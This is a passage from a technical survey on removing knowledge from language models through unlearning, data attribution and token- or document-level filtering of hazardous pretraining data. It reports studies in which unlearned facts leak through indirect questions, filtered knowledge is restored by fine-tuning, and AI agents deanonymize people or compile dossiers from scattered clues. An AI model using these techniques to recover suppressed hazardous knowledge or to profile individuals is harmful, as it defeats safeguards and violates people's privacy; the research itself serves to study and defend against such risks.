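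The form of a question also affects whether a model can still answer it after unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with six logical forms. If a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, a chain question asks on which continent he held citizenship, and an elimination question rules out the other candidates. On Qwen3-32B, NPO cut correct answers by 58.9% for direct questions and 65.9% for chain questions, but by only 15.9% for elimination questions. Some of the remaining correct answers to elimination questions may be guesses, because ruling out candidates narrows the choice. No form was always the hardest to suppress, however. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method cut correct answers by 78.6% for elimination questions and by only 21% for direct questions.

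Attributes that many people share are particularly hard to remove. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. After unlearning, at least one route still led to a person's medication in 98.7% of cases on average, compared with 30.7% for ID numbers. A common medication is easier to guess than an ID number, which probably explains part of the gap. Some models no longer gave a person's attribute but could still name the person when given the attribute. If a model can still link Alice to a painkiller that surgeons prescribe after knee operations, that link remains a clue to her surgery.

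### When other documents support the fact

Deep unlearning requires removing true facts that nobody asked to remove. By contrast, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *DUSK* that if a newspaper withdraws its article about an earthquake, the model should lose the article's wording and anything only the article reported, but keep the facts that Wikipedia also reports.

Their benchmark has 120 invented professors and five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents, tried to make it unlearn one, and asked it about the professors. The table shows how closely its answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100, for some of the nine unlearning methods.

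| Model | Only in the deleted document (lower is better) | In all five documents | Only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |

No method came close to the retrained reference. The researchers stopped each method when the last column first fell below 70, so some loss there is built into the comparison. But relative to the retrained reference, eight of the nine methods damaged the shared facts more than the facts found only in the other documents. The shared facts should have been damaged less, since four documents still supported them.

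A model can meet both demands only when nothing left in the corpus states or implies the target fact. Suppose a developer removes only Alice's own 10 documents. A model that still reports the surgery behaves as *DUSK* requires but fails the test for deep unlearning. A model that retains nothing about the surgery passes that test but has forgotten too much by the standard of *DUSK*. If the unit of protection is the fact, even a perfect retrained reference can fail, because deleting the full set leaves the colleague, the neighbour and the clinic's website in the corpus.

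Unlearning can also affect what a model recalls about people who have no connection with the request. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on personal details from the Enron emails and news articles, then unlearned 20% of the details. Before unlearning, the model answered 14.5% of direct questions correctly. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the rate was 0.49% for the unlearned details and 0.43% for the other 80%. Unlearning only 5% of the details also brought both rates below 1%.

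Such forgetting did not spread to the correspondents of the people in the forget set. A person's position in the email network had practically no correlation (−0.05) with how much the model forgot about them. Forgetting correlated more strongly with the similarity between the gradients of the person's details and those of the forget set (0.73 under gradient ascent and 0.55 under NPO). All the questions followed one template, asking for a certain type of detail about a certain person, so the method may have suppressed answers to that kind of question in general.

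Chen and colleagues partly welcome this spread, because they want to remove all the private details and assume that a developer knows only some of them. But it would be a fault if Alice's request also made the model stop giving the public phone number of a stranger's shop.

### Hints scattered through the training data

In the experiments so far, the model knew each supporting fact separately, and someone had to ask the right questions to combine them. A model might also combine hints during training and learn the conclusion itself. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

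In their best-known task, they gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identifies the city. One distance places it somewhere on a large circle, two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance normally settles which point is right.

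The models were asked afterwards which city City 50337 was, and they named it correctly 56% of the time on average, with none of the distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also use the city's identity to pick out its local food, giving the right one an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Other tasks required models to combine even weaker evidence. In one, each training example showed a single flip of a biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it assigned to each bias. An example-level guarantee would offer little protection because it limits the influence of each flip, while the information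 comes from many flips combined.

The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in realistic safety-relevant cases. Results varied a lot between tasks, and GPT-3.5 did poorly when it had to identify a mixture of two unnamed functions. The training data also consisted entirely of relevant hints in a uniform format, whereas real hints would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and both models are now several generations old.

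*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several broader inferences of this kind by later models. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, with no description of it, could state that the code they write is insecure. A model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. These results concern a model's own behaviour or patterns that researchers planted, so they do not show how often a model trained on ordinary text works out a withheld fact. But they make it risky to assume that a fact is absent from a model because no document stated it.

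### Profiles built from harmless remarks

Language models can infer personal information from text that nobody planted for the purpose. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model could violate someone's privacy with a correct inference even if it had never trained on that person's data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first answer was right up to 85% of the time, and the correct answer was among its first three up to 95% of the time. The same work cost about 100 times as much and took about 240 times as long when people did it.

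A few such attributes can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that postal code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. The researchers also removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site, and had AI agents try to identify them. The agents correctly named 226 (67%), and 90% of the names they gave were right. In a larger test that matched Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles, language models found 45.1% of the true matches while keeping 99% of their answers correct. An older method without language models found 0.1%. All these users had linked their accounts publicly, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

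*Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could name the author of 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. The model also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Each time, it had only a single text and no access to the web.

A Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), describes a December study by researchers at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR, in which an AI agent compiled dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers for roughly $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read their own dossier in full rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 80% of them found at least one item shocking. One had believed that an affair was well hidden, but the agent had inferred the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped.

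The choice of unit matters to only some of these inferences. Iyyer found that accuracy depends on how much of an author's writing was in the training data, so removing everything a person wrote would probably help protect their anonymity. That removal would make little difference in the experiments by Staab and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues, where the clues came from the prompt or a web search and the model contributed general knowledge and the ability to work through many clues.

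### Two precedents and the six-step process

Governments faced this problem long before language models. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) mentions a 1951 test that used only public sources to reproduce most of a classified order of battle, the list of a military's units and their strength. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows US officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standard for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. The rule protects the combination, so the items themselves can stay public.

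The other precedent comes from medicine. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold or stress restricts the blood supply to the fingers and toes. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's often have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Neither group cited the other, and apparently nobody had combined their findings before Swanson, who proposed that fish oil might help these patients. A small controlled trial in 1989 found a benefit for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease.

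The six-step process has the same structure as Swanson's discovery, but with more links. If the papers on different steps do not cite each other, a developer who starts from the papers on one step and follows their references will not find the rest. A language model trained on the whole corpus has processed the papers on all six steps. It may not connect them unprompted, but a user who knows the goal can supply the connection.

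The family example suggests how to choose which step of a process to remove. If the third step can be done in two ways and the fifth in only one, removing a single method for the third step achieves nothing, however few papers describe it. The fifth step is the better target, provided that it cannot be worked out from general science. That condition is the hardest to check. Wu and colleagues could list every rule in their invented family, and Wang and colleagues could search a model for chains between two named characters. For a technical process, the rules are the relevant science, which no developer could list in full.

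The classification rule suggests leaving the separate steps alone and controlling their combination. A company that runs its own model could answer ordinary questions about each step but refuse to assemble them. It would then have to track what its answers reveal together. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies systems in which several AI agents each hold part of some private information, and harmless answers reveal sensitive facts only when combined. Agents that consulted each other before answering limited this leakage while losing fewer useful answers than agents that each tried to anticipate the questioner's aims alone. But no single system receives the whole pattern if someone asks about the six steps from six different accounts, or puts each question to a different company's model.

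## Tracing knowledge back to the documents it came from

To remove a fact, a developer has to find the documents the model learned it from, including those that a text search would miss. Data attribution starts from the model's behaviour and scores each document by how much it influenced that behaviour. A document that changed the model's answers about Alice's surgery should get a high score, however it is worded. By scoring every document in the corpus, a developer could in principle find the full set.

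### Scores for one document and for a group

The influence of a single document, which compares models trained with and without it, is also called its *leave-one-out effect*. The *leave-group-out effect* is the same comparison for a whole set of documents. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the effect of removing a set S from a corpus D as

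I⁻(S) = f(θ_{D∖S}) − f(θ_D),

where f is the quantity of interest, such as the model's loss on the sentence "Alice has had knee surgery", and θ_D stands for the parameters after training on D. If f is a loss, a positive effect means that the model predicts the sentence less well without S.

The memorization score is an example's leave-one-out effect on the model's prediction for that same example. *Cross-influence* measures the effect on a different example. In the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues use, the cross-influence of example i on example j is

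P(correct on j after training on D) − P(correct on j after training on D∖{i}).

This is more useful for removing a fact, because it can connect one document about Alice's surgery with another.

Scores for single documents can be very misleading, however. Suppose a model either knows a fact or doesn't, and a deletion has an effect of 1 if it removes the fact and 0 otherwise. If any one of ten documents is enough to teach the fact, each document has a leave-one-out effect of 0, because the other nine remain, but deleting all ten has an effect of 1. If the model instead needs two documents together to reach a conclusion, deleting either one has an effect of 1. The two scores add up to 2, although deleting both documents has an effect of only 1.

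The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids both problems. Imagine adding the documents to an empty corpus in random order and crediting each one with the change it causes when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If U(S) is the value of training on a set S of the n documents, then

φ(i) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

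where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. With ten interchangeable documents, only the first to arrive changes anything, and each comes first in a tenth of the orders. Each therefore gets 0.1. With two necessary documents, the second to arrive gets the credit, so each averages 0.5.

An exact Shapley value requires a model for every possible subset, which for Alice's 40 documents means about a trillion models. *Counterfactual memorization* needs far fewer. It compares the average loss of models trained on random subsets that contain a document with the average loss of models whose subsets do not. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, write the general form as

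I(xᵢ ⇒ xₜ) = E[loss on xₜ without xᵢ] − E[loss on xₜ with xᵢ].

When xᵢ and xₜ are the same document, the influence score is that document's counterfactual memorization, or self-influence. The scores for every pair of documents can be computed from one collection of models. But if each model is trained on a random half of the corpus, any one of the ten interchangeable documents makes a difference only when the other nine are all absent, which happens once in 512 cases.

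| Measure | Any one of ten documents suffices | Both of two documents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| Average effect of each over random halves | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Leave-group-out effect of all | 1 | 1 |

A technical process combines the two cases, because it needs every step but only one paper on each. Suppose two papers describe the first step of a two-step process and five describe the second. Every leave-one-out effect is 0, but the Shapley value is about 0.36 for each paper on the first step and 0.06 for each on the second. The Shapley value therefore correctly identifies the step that takes fewer deletions to remove.

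### How near copies hide each other

Meeus and colleagues measured this effect in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 original records and four near copies of each, with one token of the answer replaced in each copy.

When given the question, the model produced answers much closer to the original for the records with near copies than for the unique records, scoring 0.363 against 0.070 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1. Yet the records with near copies had lower average self-influence, 0.495 against 1.410, which on its own would suggest that the model memorized them much less. Their self-influence was low because most models that had not trained on a given version had still trained on one of the others.

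Comparing the influences on a record can reveal whether it has near copies. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near copies. The researchers then trained 1,000 image classifiers on random halves of 20,000 photographs and looked for photographs with low ratios. In the six cases they examined, the most influential other photograph was a naturally occurring near copy.

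A developer who already has one of Alice's documents could use this ratio as a warning that other documents contain the same information. It is less clear whether the ratio would work for paraphrases, since the planted copies differed by a single token. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) suggested that models with a deeper understanding of language might show strong influence between documents that have the same meaning but no text in common, but its models were too small to test this.

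### Influence functions and why they add up

Retraining a large model a thousand times to trace one fact is impractical. An influence function instead uses the trained model's gradients to estimate the effect of deleting training data. Heo and colleagues derive it as follows.

1. Training on N examples minimises their average loss. Give each example in S a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the sum of the losses in S. With ε = −1/N, the examples in S no longer count, which is the same as deleting them.
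2. At the minimum, the gradient of this total is zero. For a small ε, the parameters must therefore move by about −ε · H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ. Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move.
3. Write uᵢ for H⁻¹gᵢ. Setting ε = −1/N gives θ_{D∖S} − θ_D ≈ (1/N) Σ uᵢ.
4. Treat f as a straight line near the trained parameters. Its change is then its slope times their movement:

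I⁻(S) ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇fᵀuᵢ.

Each term depends on one example, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. The estimates add up this way because steps 2 and 4 use straight-line approximations. When the model is actually retrained, the effect of a group need not equal the sum of its members' effects.

Summing the scores of individual documents can overestimate or underestimate their combined effect. Adding two near copies helps little more than adding one, so the sum overestimates their joint benefit. If a developer deletes a large group of similar documents, the sum usually underestimates the damage, because each score measures a document's effect while the others are still there.

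Heo and colleagues keep the straight-line estimate of how the parameters move but add the curvature of f, which they write as H_f. With u_S for the sum of all the uᵢ in the group, their estimate is

I⁻(S) ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀu_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S.

The new term is a sum over pairs of examples, with κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b for each pair. When f curves upwards, κ is positive if two examples affect it in similar ways and negative if they affect it in opposite ways. For k identical documents, the first term grows in proportion to k and the second in proportion to k². If the two terms were 0.01 and 0.001 for one document about Alice, they would be 0.4 and 1.6 for 40 identical documents, and the ordinary sum would leave out four-fifths of the estimated effect.

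To test the correction, the researchers retrained small models after removing each of 50 groups of similar examples separately, usually with 400 examples per group. They compared each method's ranking of the groups with the ranking from retraining. Across six combinations of data set and model, the rank correlation for the ordinary sum ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on harder tasks. The corrected estimate did best in all six and raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

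The largest of these models was ResNet-9, a small image classifier. The network for handwritten digits had about 109,000 parameters, so a language model with eight billion is more than 70,000 times as large. The correction still extrapolates from the finished model. If that model already predicts ten documents almost perfectly, their gradients may be so small that both terms are close to zero, even though deleting all ten would erase the fact.

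Heo and colleagues used the method with Llama-3.1-8B to choose training data. They selected 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. The resulting models averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest individual scores. Choosing by individual scores did badly because the top examples repeated each other. Someone deleting documents, however, needs to remove all the repetitions, and a selection method that penalises similarity might pick one document about Alice's surgery and skip the rest.

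Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) face the same difficulty in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They score a group of documents by how much more uncertain the model's answer becomes without it, which is a sensible measure for removal. But finding the most influential group of a given size is generally intractable. Even with 1,000 candidates, there are more than 10⁷¹ ways to choose 40. In practice, they therefore measure how much a group would reduce uncertainty on its own, and by this measure a second copy of a document adds little.

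### Opposing effects within a group

Suppose 20 documents say Alice had surgery and another 20 call this a rumour. Their influence scores could nearly cancel, making the group look unimportant even though both halves strongly affect the model. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the ordinary estimate of a group's influence is equivalent to replacing every member with the group's average. The estimate's error tended to be larger when the members' scores varied more around that average.

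Their method divides the group into clusters and gives each cluster r its own weight α_r:

θ = θ_D + Σ α_r Δ_r,

where Δ_r is the movement of the parameters that the ordinary method predicts from removing cluster r. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary estimate. The method instead chooses the weights by taking into account the curvature of the deleted examples' own losses, which the ordinary estimate ignores.

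The researchers compared using two clusters with a simpler correction that gives the whole group one weight. They measured the results with R², which is 1 if the predicted effects match the reference exactly. With two clusters, the median R² rose from 0.891 to 0.945 on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish, from 0.965 to 0.975 on ResNet-9, and from 0.993 to 0.995 on handwritten digits. The ordinary estimate already ranked the groups accurately in these tests, so the main improvement was in predicting the size of the effects.

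This is weaker evidence about deletion than the tests by Heo and colleagues. The reference was an adjusted version of the existing model, which had to stay close to the original in its parameters and outputs, rather than a retrained model. The groups were also random, whereas documents about one fact resemble each other. The clusters would help a developer notice that a group contains conflicting documents, but they have not been shown to predict what happens when an entire subject is removed from the corpus.

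### From one query to a concept

Attribution results also depend on the text chosen as the query. An influence function estimates how each training document affects the loss on that text, and the documents with the highest scores often share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which keyword search could match or beat influence-based methods at finding the documents a fact came from.

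*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method could divide a document's influence score among its tokens. In larger models, the influential documents were more often related to the query by theme than by exact wording. But influence fell to almost zero when a document contained the query's key phrases in reverse order. A developer who uses "Alice had an operation at the clinic" as the query might therefore miss a document that mentions the clinic's operation first and names Alice last.

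Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on a particular answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction v in the model's hidden states. A linear probe can supply this direction, as can a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. If a(x) is the hidden state for a test text x, the score of training example i is

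∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Concept Influence still needs a test text but, unlike ordinary influence functions, does not explain that text's exact words. For one answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the scores, the researchers built four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless examples and half flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They trained models of seven and eight billion parameters on these sets, removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Another language model then rated how "evil" the new model's answers were. On all four sets, filtering with Concept Influence reduced the trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions.

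Vector Filter, a much faster method, skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. It sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes, which have little obvious connection with evil, but it did best on a real set of conversations with an assistant. Training on all the conversations gave an evil score of about 2.3 out of 100 and an instruction-following score of 67. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score.

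These experiments show that attribution can find examples with a large effect on a general trait. Alice's surgery is a much narrower target, and a model may have no clean direction for it. A probe for one step of the six-step process seems more realistic, but someone would first have to collect texts about that step to train it.

*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar change for image generators. If a model draws Pikachu in pencil, attribution for the whole picture tends to find other pencil drawings. Concept-TRAK instead uses the difference between the model's predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing" as the target, so that the highest scores go to training images from which the model learned about Pikachu.

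In one test, the researchers trained an image generator on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. They then generated red triangles and examined the ten training images with the highest scores. On average, 80% had the right shape when shape was the target, and 90% had the right colour when colour was the target. Two methods for whole images found only blue triangles. With photographs of faces, Concept-TRAK scored 97% on a combination of features missing from training, compared with 67% for the best alternative. The alternative did slightly better on combinations included in training.

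Neither test shows that the top images caused the model to learn the concept, since a simple search for triangles would also get a perfect score for shape. Another benchmark gives better evidence of cause, because the researchers taught the model a new word from a few sample images, then hid those images among 100,000 others. On 48 test cases, the method recovered 95.5% of the samples in its top ten, compared with 4% for the method it was based on. Park and colleagues argue that the usual retraining test does not apply to individual concepts, so they did not check whether deleting the top images would remove a concept.

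### Dividing credit between data providers

Companies may also want to use attribution to pay the people who supply data, and the choice of unit changes how much credit each person gets. Suppose any one of the 30 explicit documents is enough to teach a model about Alice's surgery. Alice wrote 10 of them, and 20 other people wrote one each. Under the Shapley value, Alice gets 1/21 of the credit, or about 5%, if each person counts as one player, and a third if each document counts separately.

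Treating each provider as one player therefore rewards people for splitting their data between several accounts. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a *shell company attack*. They prove that it raises a provider's expected total when the gains from additional data shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, a common pattern in machine learning.

A provider can also gain by splitting its data between accounts when data are valuable only in combination. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which a model needs the data of two providers, A and B, and each receives half the credit. If A divides its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, each of the three accounts receives a third, so A gets two-thirds for the same data. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no payment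 rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent people from profiting by opening more accounts.

Lee and colleagues solve the splitting problem by calculating a Shapley value for every document and adding up the values of each provider's documents. Alice then gets a third of the credit however many accounts she uses. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five conditions:

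- data that never change the result get nothing;
- groups of equivalent data get equal credit;
- if two measures of performance are added together, so are the credits;
- the credits add up to the total value;
- a group's credit does not depend on how other people's data are divided.

This rule can require a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of evaluations that grows slightly faster than the number of documents, and each evaluation usually requires a trained model. The rule also does not stop people from increasing their share by copying data. If Alice posted each of her 10 documents twice, she would own 20 of 40 equivalent documents, and her share would rise from a third to a half.

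Burnat and Davidson therefore group copies and near copies before calculating the credit, so that each group counts as one player. They tested this on artificial data from eight providers, one of whom split and copied their data across multiple accounts. Under the ordinary Shapley value, that provider's payment rose to 1.74 times the honest amount. With copies grouped, it was 0.96 times that amount. When the provider split the data without copying any of it, the payment was 1.61 times the honest amount, about the same as without grouping, because nothing in the data showed that the accounts belonged to one person. Looser matching raised it to 1.84 times by also grouping data from unrelated providers. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining their method with the rule from Lee and colleagues.

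A share of the credit is a poor guide to how much knowledge deletion would remove. Alice's share is a third, but deleting her documents would not necessarily remove a third of what the model knows about her surgery, because the other 20 explicit documents would remain.

### Choosing documents to delete

A developer can still use attribution to find candidates for deletion that a text search would miss. One way is to inspect the highest-scoring documents, delete those that concern the surgery, retrain and ask the model again. If it still gives the fact, some relevant documents remain. Each round can also reveal documents whose effect others had hidden. Once nine of ten interchangeable documents are gone, the leave-one-out effect of the tenth rises from 0 to 1. But every round requires training a new model, so a developer would probably use a much smaller model than the one intended for release.

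If the small model no longer answers correctly, the deletions were enough for that model and those questions. A larger model might still learn the fact from a hint that had no measurable effect on the smaller one, or combine several documents that each scored close to zero. Attribution can add documents to the forget set, but it cannot prove that the set is complete, so a removal guarantee still covers only the documents in the set.

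## Filtering hazardous knowledge by document or by token

Data attribution needs a trained model. A developer who hasn't trained one yet can instead search the corpus for hazardous material, remove what they find and train only on the rest. The resulting model is in effect the retrained reference for the removed text, so that text has no leftover influence to estimate. The developer still doesn't know how much hazardous text the search missed or how much the model can infer from the text that stayed.

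### How a classifier filters a corpus

Developers can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so they use a classifier, a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be hazardous. Filtering usually has four steps.

1. Experts or a large language model label a sample of texts as hazardous or harmless.
2. The developer trains a small, cheap classifier on this sample.
3. The classifier scores every piece of text in the corpus.
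4. The developer removes the pieces that score above a chosen threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest.

Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall, the share of hazardous text that it removes, but usually lowers precision, the share of removed text that is hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that removed over 8% of the training data, with a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. If a filter with these rates removed 8 million documents from a corpus of 100 million, about 4.5 million of them would be harmless, and the filter would still miss about 72,000 hazardous documents.

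The choice between filtering by document and by token matters because hazardous and harmless text often occur in the same document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, searched for medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and found that only about 23% of the documents had none. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would discard one non-medical token for every medical one and leave the medical passages in the other documents.

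A model can learn from short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally quoted a phrase in French, and the model picked up some basic French. Similarly, a long textbook chapter on ordinary chemistry might describe one step of the six-step process in a single paragraph. A document filter must either discard the whole chapter or keep the paragraph, whereas a token filter can remove only the paragraph.

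### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove clinical knowledge, such as symptoms and treatments, while keeping biology, which is closely related.

To label single tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find about 600 medical features in an existing language model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" was labelled, not only its last word. This procedure took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a smaller classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can refer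 to a disease or to a computer program.

They then filtered the tokens in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still receives the medical tokens as context, but training ignores its predictions of them. The loss for a text becomes

L(θ) = −Σ log f_θ(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), summed only over tokens that the classifier did not flag.

With *token removal*, the developer also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. For example, the classifier might flag "pneumonia" in the sentence "She had pneumonia, so she stayed at home". Under loss masking, the model is not trained to predict this word, but it still uses the word to predict "stayed at home" and can learn something about pneumonia from that. Token removal prevents this but makes the text less coherent.

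The researchers first compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two filters made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model predicted biology text better.

### Reading a compute slowdown of 7,000

They measured each filter's strength by its *compute slowdown*, C/C₀, where C is the compute used to train on filtered data and C₀ is the smaller amount needed to reach the same loss on medical text with unfiltered data.

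For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. If the filtered training run cost $700,000, an unfiltered run that reached the same medical loss would cost about $100 in the comparison with token removal and about $23,000 in the comparison with document filtering.

The slowdown can also be expressed as a model size. Rathi and Radford increased training data along with parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of the model's size. A slowdown of 7,000 times therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about √7,000, or 84, times smaller. The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The smallest model in their main experiments had 61 million parameters, so they probably got the figure of 7,000 by extending a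 fitted curve, and it may be imprecise. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters, well within the range they tested.

Both filters became more effective as the models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend for models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from their training data harmed predictions about viral proteins but not about others. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found this trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that much of what a small model learns from any text is general knowledge of language, which it can learn just as well from other documents, while a larger model learns more of the specialised content that filtering removes.

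The filtered models' loss on medical text still fell as they grew, but more slowly than the loss of unfiltered models. A growing slowdown therefore does not mean that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones.

The slowdown of 7,000 applies to training on a general corpus. Someone who wants the knowledge back can fine-tune the model on medical texts alone, so restoring it need not take 7,000 times as much compute. Rathi and Radford measured how many medical tokens this took, and compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal states on the unwanted subject towards random values. Recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. Undoing token removal thus took about nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, although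 token removal's compute slowdown was more than 200 times as large.

### Scores on medical and other subjects

Loss masking acts directly on the predictions that loss measures, so loss is a somewhat unfair test of it. Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models multiple-choice questions. On two collections of medical exam questions, the models trained on filtered data scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not drop noticeably.

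The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had another language model judge the answers. Token filtering made the answers 10 times less correct according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times according to a figure caption. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal answered that a cold is a lack of heat.

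A model trained with token filtering can still learn which questions to refuse. When the researchers trained models to refuse medical questions and answer all others, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this explanation, the token-filtered model was poor at distinguishing one medical field from another.

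### Two studies with hazardous subjects

Two teams had already tested document filters on knowledge closer to real hazards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They evaluated the models on WMDP, a public benchmark whose biology questions test harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects, and the strong version of the filter deleted every document containing at least two of them. A weaker version sent such documents to a classifier for a second decision, but only in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

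In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart trained on the same number of examples.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents removed | 8.42% in the main stage and 9.36% in the last (strong filter) | Not published |
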